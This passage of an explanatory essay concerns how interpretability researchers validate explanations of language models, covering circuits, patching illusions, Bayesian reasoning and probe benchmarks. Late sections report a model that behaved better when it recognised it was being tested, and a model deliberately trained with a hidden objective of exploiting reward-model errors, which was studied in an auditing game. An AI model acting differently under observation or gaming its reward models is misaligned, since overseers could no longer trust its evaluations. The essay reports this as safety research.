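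The account also led to a new prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account does not cover.

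### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit against three criteria. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit alone, with every other attention head held at its average activity.

Faithfulness requires the difference between the model's score and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's score of 3.56. But a deliberately naive circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers, among other components, came closer, within 0.1 of the model's score.

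Faithfulness is not enough because a network might contain two complete circuits for the same task, and either one alone would reproduce its behaviour. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the researcher removes the same set of heads K from both. The incompleteness score is

|F(M without K) − F(C without K)|,

and it should be small for every K. There are about 67 million subsets of 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues could try only some of them. The scores were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search designed to find bad cases reached 3.09, which is nearly as large as the model's entire preference for the right name. The naive circuit failed the easier tests as well, so the full circuit is better, but it isn't complete.

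Minimality requires every head to contribute. Many heads have backups that can take over when they are removed, so Wang and colleagues first removed some other heads and then checked whether removing the head in question still had an effect. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. This is a low threshold, and they could choose which other heads to remove in each case.

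The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, a large part of GPT-2 small that sits between the attention layers and processes the activity at each word separately. Wang and colleagues left these layers intact. They could remove any one except the first without much harm, but when they removed all of those after the first, the model could no longer do the task. They have therefore described what the heads do when the rest of the model is working normally.

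### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, they expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had started copying the name. Researchers call this self-repair, and the heads that took over are the backup name movers in the table.

Someone who had relied on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, when in fact later components had compensated for their loss. Path patching had already shown that the name movers have a large direct effect on the output. Quirke and colleagues avoid this mistake by isolating the German neuron's direct contribution with a method that stops later components from reacting.

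Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups exist because GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they did not test this. Of the eight backup heads they studied, four had behaved much like name movers before the ablation, and the rest had done other things, such as copying the wrong name. So an ablation can change what a head does, and the undamaged network may seldom use a mechanism discovered after one.

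### Six circuits tested against chance

A faithfulness gap of 0.46 means little without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns similar criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. Researchers had found four of these in trained networks. The other two came from networks whose weights were compiled from a short program, so the right circuit was known.

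The strictest tests set three conditions:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit.
- Independence: once someone removes the circuit, how well the remaining network does on an example should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection that someone has added at random.

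The hard-coded circuits behaved as they should. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The name circuit and a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one failed all three tests.

These failures are less serious than they sound. A circuit can fail the tests of equivalence and independence for any detectable departure from the ideal, and Wang and colleagues had already reported that theirs fell 13 per cent short. In a more lenient test, the name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with as many as 90 per cent of the model's connections. The result on minimality is new. Wang and colleagues had shown that every head contributes, but Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections between components with little effect. The circuit therefore seems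 to contain roughly the right heads but too many connections.

Passing results also call for caution. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test detects no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a bad circuit. They also found that, with some replacement values, removing the name circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. They conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

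### A swap that works through a dormant route

If knocking out a component can mislead, one might hope that a successful swap cannot, since it makes the network do something specific. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that it can. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

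y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output, but it is zero for every input.

We now patch from input 5 into input 1, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the same as the network's output for input 5. The swap succeeds even though neither unit carries the signal when the network runs normally. The disconnected unit's activation differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant unit, which can affect the output.

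Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first, both in layer 8's MLP, which contributes little to the name circuit, and in the residual stream just after it. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

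| What they swapped | Preference reduced by | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer nearly halved the preference, even though swapping everything in the layer did not reduce it at all. Most of the effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. They conclude that the swap had created a route for the information. They accept the direction in the residual stream as genuine, partly because another direction, calculated from what shifts the name movers' attention, also worked.

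Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. In the copying network, they apply it to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching that unit's value from input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5, but after they remove the disconnected part, the output is only 1.8. By this test, a sound direction would count as an illusion.

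This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. But the illusory direction then also gives 5, because in such a small network both directions have the same connected part. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in the copying network with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it there.

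They also object that the swap in the MLP layer flipped only 4.2 per cent of predictions, and they would call that a failure to find anything. They note that halving a preference can be trivial if the model gave its preferred answer a probability of only 50.5 per cent to begin with. That is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 small's preference is much stronger than this. For a typical sentence, the swap would cut the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Several components often contribute to the same task, so a shift of this size from one direction is worth explaining.

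Their deeper objection is to the word "illusion". They regard dormant routes as real facts about how a network represents things, which good methods should reveal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial in the copying network, because a change of coordinates swaps their roles. They think it is real in GPT-2, where such a change would have to mix the activity of different components. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that the genuine direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the whole site (140.7 against 123.6 per cent), so a part having more effect than the whole is not in itself a sign of an illusion.

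Specifying which claim the swap is meant to support resolves much of this dispute. A successful swap shows that changing this direction can change the output, even if the route is normally dormant. But Makelov and colleagues are right that it isn't enough to show that the network uses this direction to process names. Swapping natural activity through the whole MLP layer did not shift the output the expected way, which is strong evidence against that second claim.

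Wu and colleagues' experiments largely support the name circuit. They found the position of the name mainly in layer 8, where leaving out either of Wang and colleagues' two S-inhibition heads reduced the effect most. But Wu and colleagues needed nearly all the heads in the layer to recover the full effect, so the work seems less neatly divided among heads than in the table of roles.

### Validation is not identification

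Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem is general. Faithfulness, completeness and interchange accuracy are validation metrics, which measure the effects of an intervention. Identification goes further by showing that, under stated assumptions, the result supports the proposed mechanism and not another. Economists normally state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

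In an audit of ten well-known interpretability papers, none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions in part, and four not at all. Five offered a validation metric as causal support without separating it from identification, three did so partly, and only two clearly kept them apart. Two people then coded another 30 papers. None of these had a dedicated section either, and between 19 and 26 substituted a metric for identification, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved.

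The larger audit is much weaker evidence than it looks from its numbers. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely mention a section on assumptions even if the paper had one. They also agreed only modestly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The evidence that such sections are missing therefore comes mainly from the first ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and one person coded. Some of that coding also seems harsh. Wang and colleagues got no credit for a falsifiability test, even though their completeness search found evidence against the circuit.

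The argument doesn't depend on the audit, however, because the name circuit shows why the assumptions matter. Lin and Liu list three that activation patching needs:

1. The proposed components account for every route by which the network does the task. The search for bad cases, with its score of 3.09, suggests that this is false of the name circuit.
2. Patching does not switch on a route that is normally dormant. The backup heads and the direction in the MLP layer are both apparent exceptions.
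3. The metric captures the behaviour in question. The logit difference compares only two names, and GPT-2 small gave the right one an average probability of just 49 per cent. A component that helps the model decide to output a name at all could be important and not register.

The experiments point to two more assumptions. The first is that the replacement removes only the intended information. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three different names, because averages from the ordinary sentences would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated. Redwood Research objects to all averages because they may be values the network never produces, and prefers activity from other real inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* found that such choices can determine where a circuit appears to be. The second assumption is that the test inputs represent the cases the claim covers.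 Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, and adding one sentence about Mary made the S-inhibition heads do something new.

Readers would know what to test next if authors stated these assumptions. If Wang and colleagues had listed the absence of dormant routes as an assumption, their own backup heads would have been a counterexample, a year before Makelov and colleagues found another. Writing the assumptions down would not make them true, and Lin and Liu accept that authors might copy out a standard list without thinking about it.

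## Compare explanations: simplicity, unification and probability

A patching experiment can succeed even if the proposed mechanism is wrong, because a different mechanism might produce the same result. Many philosophers think that evidence in general can fit more than one hypothesis, and that we accept a hypothesis only when it explains the evidence better than its rivals do.

Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has learned, neurons in both halves of part of its motor cortex show a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity by itself, both might hold it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, the normal pattern soon returned. When they silenced both, it had not returned by the end of the wait. In the best explanation, which combined the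 last two proposals, either half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

### The loveliest explanation

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, gives the standard version, which we can write as a rule:

1. E is the evidence.
2. If H were true, it would explain E.
3. No available rival would explain E as well.
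4. Therefore, accept H.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that people often reason like this in science and everyday life. They disagree about the exact form of the rule and whether it is justified.

*Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) points out that scientists can only occasionally judge a hypothesis by deduction, as when a result contradicts it, so they usually need another guide. Lipton thought that telling them to infer the likeliest explanation would not help, because they want to know how to recognise it. He suggested that they treat the "loveliest" explanation as the best, meaning the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true.

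Suppose a unit is active on French novels and on French names in English text, but inactive on Spanish, and that ablating it makes the model worse at predicting French. The label "French" explains all of this. The label "accented letters" might explain the activity on novels, but it needs a separate explanation for why the unit is inactive on Spanish, which also has accents, and active on unaccented names like "Dupont".

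It is less clear why a lovely explanation should be true. A conspiracy theory can connect many facts and still be false. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, argues that finding explanations is a goal in its own right, and that looking for simple or unifying hypotheses cannot replace it. He contrasts inferring the best explanation with inferring the only one, which requires evidence against the others. Lange, in *Putting Explanation Back into "Inference to the Best Explanation"*, reports that many philosophers would give a hypothesis credit for predicting well but no extra credit for explaining well.

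### A severe test and a hundred labels

Bayesian confirmation replaces the judgement about which explanation is loveliest with a calculation. Each hypothesis H starts with a prior probability P(H), which is how credible it was before the evidence E came in. Bayes's theorem then gives its new probability:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. To get P(E), we multiply each hypothesis's prior by its P(E | H) and add the results.

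Suppose that exactly one of 100 labels is right for a unit, that "French text" is one of them, and that we have no reason to favour any of them in advance. Each has a prior of 0.01. We run a test that the unit will pass with probability 0.95 if "French text" is right and 0.01 if any other label is right. The unit passes, so the probability that it is a French unit becomes

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.0194 ≈ 0.49.

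The probability of the label "French text" has risen from 1 per cent to about 49 per cent. The label is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though the test had a severity of 0.99 against every rival on the list. Any one rival would probably have failed, but there are 99 of them, and together they were about as likely to produce a pass as the right label was. With 10,000 equally likely labels, the same result would leave "French text" below 1 per cent.

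If the hypothesis passed a second test with the same error rates, its probability would rise from 49 to about 99 per cent, provided that the two tests are independent. Independence is hard to achieve by repeating the same kind of test. Testing on more ordinary French prose, for example, would not distinguish "French text" from "the next word should be French", so a different kind of test provides much stronger evidence. This is a good Bayesian reason to give weight, as Whewell did, to success across different kinds of fact.

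The calculation also assumed that the right label was on the list. Suppose we set aside a probability of 0.2 for labels that nobody has thought of and divide the other 0.8 among the original 100. The probability of "French text" ends up at 43 per cent if a unit with an unlisted label would pass 1 per cent of the time, but at 7 per cent if it would pass half the time. We can't say which figure is closer, because we don't know what the missing labels are.

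Comparisons between listed labels are safer. Passing the test favours "French text" over "Spanish text" by 95 to 1, whatever other labels might be possible. We can therefore use Bayesian reasoning to rank the labels we have, but the ranking doesn't show that the top one is probably right.

Several labels may also be right at once. The philosopher Schupbach argues that comparing explanations should sometimes lead us to accept more than one of them, or none. We have reason to accept two labels for the German neuron in Pythia, which has direct and indirect effects, and to suspend judgement on the French unit, which stands at 49 per cent.

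### What makes an explanation good?

The most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to neural networks is by Kola Ayonrinde of the UK AI Security Institute and Louis Jaburi. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, first define which explanations count as mechanistic. An explanation must be:

- model-level: about the network itself, and not the software around it that, for example, chooses words from its output;
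- ontic: about things that really exist in the network;
- causal-mechanistic: a step-by-step account of how causes lead to the behaviour, without gaps;
- falsifiable: able to yield predictions that could fail.

Requiring an explanation to be falsifiable and to describe a causal chain without gaps is a high standard. "This unit is active on French text" is falsifiable but describes no causal chain. Even the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has gaps, since it doesn't explain what the MLP layers contribute.

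An explanation can also meet all four conditions and still be useless. A complete record of every multiplication and addition that a network performs on an input is accurate and causal, and it has no gaps. But it is as complicated as the network, and does not help us predict what the network will do with the next input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore need another way to choose among explanations that meet the conditions. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), proposes a set of explanatory virtues, which they regard as signs that an explanation is true. They say three matter most: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that was not available when someone devised the explanation) and being hard to vary.

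The last comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is easy to vary if we could adjust it to fit almost any result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if every small edit to it lowers the score

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. This resembles the score that Hitchcock and Sober use to guard against overfitting. If our French unit fires on one Spanish poem, we could change the label to "French text and this poem". The new label fits the data better but is more complicated, and the score drops if the penalty outweighs the improvement.

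They also give a formula for co-explanation, which is how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one at a time:

log [P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))].

Suppose an explanation implies that two results each have a probability of 1/2 and always occur together. Their joint probability is then 1/2, instead of the 1/4 it would be if they were independent. The ratio is 2, or one bit in base-2 logarithms.

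Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to rate four methods. Clustering a network's inputs or activations gives testable summaries but no causal account. Sparse autoencoders also do well on falsifiability, but their explanations can be easy to vary. Some features hardly affect the network's output, so their activity is in effect a free parameter, and researchers often add more features without a clear reason. Circuit analysis is causal and falsifiable, but does poorly on unification because researchers usually study each circuit separately and seldom appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the fourth method, compact proofs, highest.

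These ratings are the pair's own judgements, although they publish the rubric. Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs, so it would be useful to see whether other people using the rubric reach the same ranking. The rubric mostly measures whether a method rewards a virtue, and it can't be used to determine whether a particular label is correct.

The paper also recommends looking for general laws, so that researchers don't just catalogue features without asking how they arose. Simon and colleagues hope that a mathematical theory of learning will help by making the field's assumptions explicit and explaining how mechanisms develop during training. If a law predicted which circuits a network should learn, researchers could base their priors on more than what seems plausible to them.

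### Counting bits

Simplicity is the virtue that people appeal to most. They may mean that an explanation mentions few things, or that it has a short description length, which is the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to write it down.

Counting active directions and measuring description length can give different answers about which explanation is simpler. Suppose one sparse autoencoder has 1,000 directions, of which ten are active on a typical token, and another has a million, of which eight are active. The large one is simpler by the first measure because it uses fewer directions per token. But specifying which eight of a million directions are active takes about 144 bits, while specifying which ten of 1,000 takes only about 78. If recording each active direction's strength takes another eight bits, the totals are about 208 bits for the large autoencoder and 158 for the small one.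 The small one is therefore simpler by description length, even before we count the bits needed to describe the directions themselves.

Larger autoencoders can split a feature such as "French" into narrower ones, and counting active directions gives no reason to stop splitting. Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed judging autoencoders by description length instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that this avoids unwanted splitting and gives a principled way to choose the autoencoder's size. They concede that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the resulting features matter to what the network does.

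We can also use description length to set priors, giving an explanation that takes L bits to write down a prior proportional to 2^(−L). Each extra bit halves the prior, so a label ten bits longer than its rival starts out about 1,000 times less probable. But the length depends on the language used. "French" is a single word in English because English speakers already have the concept, but defining it in terms of strings of letters would take a very long description. Someone who uses this prior is therefore betting that the network's concepts are ones people have short names for.

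### Turning an explanation into a proof

Compact proofs reduce this dependence on language by measuring how much work an explanation saves. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. If we understand how the network works, we should be able to prove this without checking every input.

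Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, and copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

There are about 17 million possible inputs (64⁴), so testing them all is feasible. This gives the exact accuracy, but takes a lot of computing and uses no understanding of the network. Shorter proofs rely on the explanation to skip cases. For example, if the order of the numbers hardly affects the network, there is no need to check every order separately. The proof assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. This is stricter than the ablations in the name circuit, which replaced the missing parts with average values.

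| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the main paths through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some quantities hardly vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of work, but using one more fact about the network doubles the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better when the simplified account of attention fitted the network more closely. The quality of a proof is therefore some evidence of the quality of the explanation behind it, and using this evidence doesn't require an independent list of what the components do.

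A poor guarantee is harder to interpret. The explanation could be wrong, or it could be right about the main mechanism while the rest of the network is messy. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices at once, the error in each was small, but they couldn't rule out that the errors would add up in the worst possible way, so the guarantee became useless. In the actual network the errors mostly didn't add up, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why they don't.

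The method has two bigger limits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. The proof also needs an exact definition of success. One exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has written one for recognizing French text, let alone a deceptive answer.

### Why should a network be simple in human terms?

Preferring simple explanations makes sense only if the truth tends to be simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give one reason to expect this of networks. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities can be described more briefly than a list of cases. They admit that networks also memorise some answers and sometimes rely on collections of unreliable shortcuts, so the argument is stronger for behaviour that generalises well, such as handling French, than for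 a network's oddities.

Even then, a mechanism could be simple without being simple to us. A few lines of matrix arithmetic might have no short translation into English. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" to mean concepts that a network relies on but people could never understand. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the hope that few such concepts matter. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of certain kinds of intelligence, given enough time and good explanations. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. They say that the field depends on the weak form, but they argue for neither form and leave others to make the idea precise and prove it.

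Optimism is therefore a good reason to look for human explanations, but it gives us little reason to accept any particular one. If optimism is false, interpretability researchers will have wasted some effort looking. But someone who accepts a label because it is short and familiar has already assumed that optimism is true of that component.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that human concepts affect explanations, which they call "theory-laden". They say this is true even of sparse autoencoders, which can seem to rely on the data alone. Anyone who uses one has already assumed that the network represents features as directions and that few are active at once. They also think human priors belong in an explanation, because people have to understand it. That is a good reason to prefer a familiar label when explaining a network to someone, but it isn't evidence that the network uses the familiar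 concept, so it shouldn't raise the label's prior.

### Would success be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that features are real. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Neural networks also predict new cases accurately, and they argue that this would be a miracle if nothing inside the networks corresponded to anything in the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of a network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions on those activations have the expected effects, it would be a miracle if the explanation were not roughly right.

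The first half of the argument shows only that a network must be sensitive to French somehow if it predicts French well. It doesn't show that any particular direction represents French. The second half is more useful because it concerns a particular explanation and requires success at every step, not just in the final output.

However, anyone using this argument can easily commit the base-rate fallacy. A false explanation may be very unlikely to succeed, but if most of the explanations researchers try are false, many of the successful ones will be false too. In the French unit example, a false label had only a 1 per cent chance of passing the test, but a label that passed still had about a 50 per cent chance of being false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to a version of the argument by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids the fallacy by accounting for how often theories in a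 field succeed. To use it in interpretability, we would need to know how often explanations of a given kind succeed, but few researchers publish their failures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that current statistical tests may be much too weak to show that an explanation matches the network's internal steps.

### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised the best-known objection to inference to the best explanation. We can only choose among the explanations we have thought of, and they may all be false. We would then be choosing the best of a bad lot. This could have happened with the neurons in InceptionV1 that compare fine and coarse detail, if researchers had considered only that they might detect edges or textures.

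Dellsén divides the replies into those that revise the rule and those that reject the objection as fallacious or misguided. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, revises the rule to require that we have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before we infer the best one. We can therefore use the rule only fairly late in an inquiry, when we already know a good deal about the subject.

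Davey's requirement suits interpretability well. The researchers who studied curve detectors tested several rival labels and read the weights before they settled on one. Someone who has read twenty passages and thought of two labels has not done enough to settle on one. The requirement doesn't say how to tell when we have surveyed enough explanations, but we can check roughly by asking people who haven't seen the proposed label to suggest their own. If they keep coming up with serious rivals, it is too early to choose. This check would not help with an alien concept, because nobody we asked could suggest it.

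## Judge by use: prediction and control in place of truth

Van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that scientists can accept a theory without believing it is true. He later responded to the problem of the bad lot without looking for a better way to find true explanations.

On van Fraassen's account, accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is correct. Scientists who accept it also commit themselves to using its concepts to explain results and plan experiments. They can accept atomic theory in this sense and remain agnostic about whether atoms exist. Van Fraassen thought that simplicity is a reason to use a theory but not to believe it, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as a sign of truth.

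His distinction applies awkwardly to neural networks, because their weights and activations are all observable. However, nobody can observe whether those numbers represent French. A follower of van Fraassen could accept the label "French text" as a way of organising predictions about when a unit is active and what ablating it does, without taking a position on whether the unit represents anything. This standard is still demanding, because the predictions have to be right for every input, including those nobody has tried.

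Many people who want to judge interpretability by its uses ask only whether a hypothesis, or the tool that produced it, helps with a particular job, such as predicting what a model will do.

### Tasks with an answer key

In a 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Stephen Casper complained that interpretability had produced few tools engineers could use, and argued for judging methods by whether they help with practical problems. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) states this position more fully. It explains why the company's interpretability team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Sparse autoencoders still left significant errors when they reconstructed a network's activations, and self-repair made interventions hard to interpret. Meanwhile, researchers were doing useful things with a very incomplete understanding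 of their models.

The team now begins with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as identifying hidden goals in future models. It then picks a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track progress towards that goal. For hidden goals, researchers could train a known goal into a model and see whether colleagues who haven't been told the goal can find it. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting the model, and developing new ones only when those fail.

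This approach is attractive because a task can have known correct answers even when a claim about function has none. Nobody can look up whether a direction represents harmful intent, but people can label requests as harmful or harmless and count how many a classifier gets right. The approach also avoids the problem of the bad lot, because choosing the best available tool doesn't require any of the candidates to be good.

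Testing a method on a task can also show that researchers have been improving the wrong thing. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. The team now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing them on tasks. Korznikov and colleagues have since tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance.

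The team's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

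This was useful to know, and researchers could find it out without identifying a circuit. But the 8 per cent is informative only if subtracting the direction reduced the model's awareness of being tested and had no other relevant effect. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened, but ruling it out would require evidence about what the direction does, so researchers can't use the result here without also making a claim about the direction's function.

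### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If a sparse autoencoder separates a network's activations into meaningful features, a classifier that reads only a few of those features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page. They ran the text through Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and trained classifiers on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained five standard kinds of classifier directly on the activations.

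They then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks whichever does best on a validation set and uses it on new data. If autoencoder probes are useful, adding them should improve results on the new data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes would have slightly lowered average performance.

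Kantamneni and colleagues expected autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples and made the classes very unequal in size. The autoencoder probes still brought no meaningful improvement. In a direct comparison with ordinary logistic regression, they also did no better when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

An earlier study had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. It used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the earlier method, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes outperformed the competing probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the competing probes could also use the whole text instead of only the last token. The group admits in *Takeaways From Our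 Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for autoencoders had tricked them at first, and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

One of the failures also exposed a bad label. An automated system had described a feature as responding to "mentions of living rooms". On English sentences, a classifier using only this feature scored a sentence containing the phrase "living room" above one without it 99 per cent of the time. On French translations, it did so only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so "the English phrase *living room*" would have been a better label.

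Google DeepMind's own test was on a task with more practical importance, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results for probes in March 2025. Some requests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The researchers kept back two of the jailbreaks for testing, along with requests from other datasets. They also included harmless requests that look dangerous, such as one for synonyms of the key words in a harmful prompt.

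A linear probe on the full activations did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could fit them, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

An engineer who needs a detector for harmful requests can reasonably conclude from these scores that the linear probe is the better choice, but the scores are much weaker evidence about whether the autoencoder's features are real. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case the autoencoder would have no such feature to find, and the probe would work by combining many related concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the autoencoder may have missed it, which would produce the same scores.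 Kantamneni and colleagues similarly accept that even a network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

Both groups found autoencoders helpful for spotting faults in their data. For example, one feature responded mainly to punctuation, and it distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing because the ChatGPT passages more often ended with a full stop. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could have discovered this with logistic regression too.

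### The auditing game

Google DeepMind's team still values sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. A classifier can't test this, because the researcher must choose the category beforehand. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) presents a more suitable test.

Researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including exploiting their errors. Reward models are systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

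The organisers of the game know the correct answer because they planted the objective themselves. But a team could win without learning much about the network. Google DeepMind notes that a small fraction of the data given to teams consisted of the suspicious documents used to plant the objective, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for those documents. It still thinks the game contributed real insights, but doubts that the same approach would find a goal that nobody had planted.

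To credit a tool with such a success, we need to know whether the team would have succeeded without it. Comparing teams with different access doesn't isolate any one tool's contribution, and with only four teams, differences in skill or luck could matter a lot. More recent work therefore uses many models and automated investigators. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on a collection of models with hidden behaviours, and another benchmark from 2026 controls what an investigator could learn just by asking.

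### Would it have been enough to ask?

A tool that reads a network's internals may seem to reveal its hidden rule when anyone could have learned the rule by prompting the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

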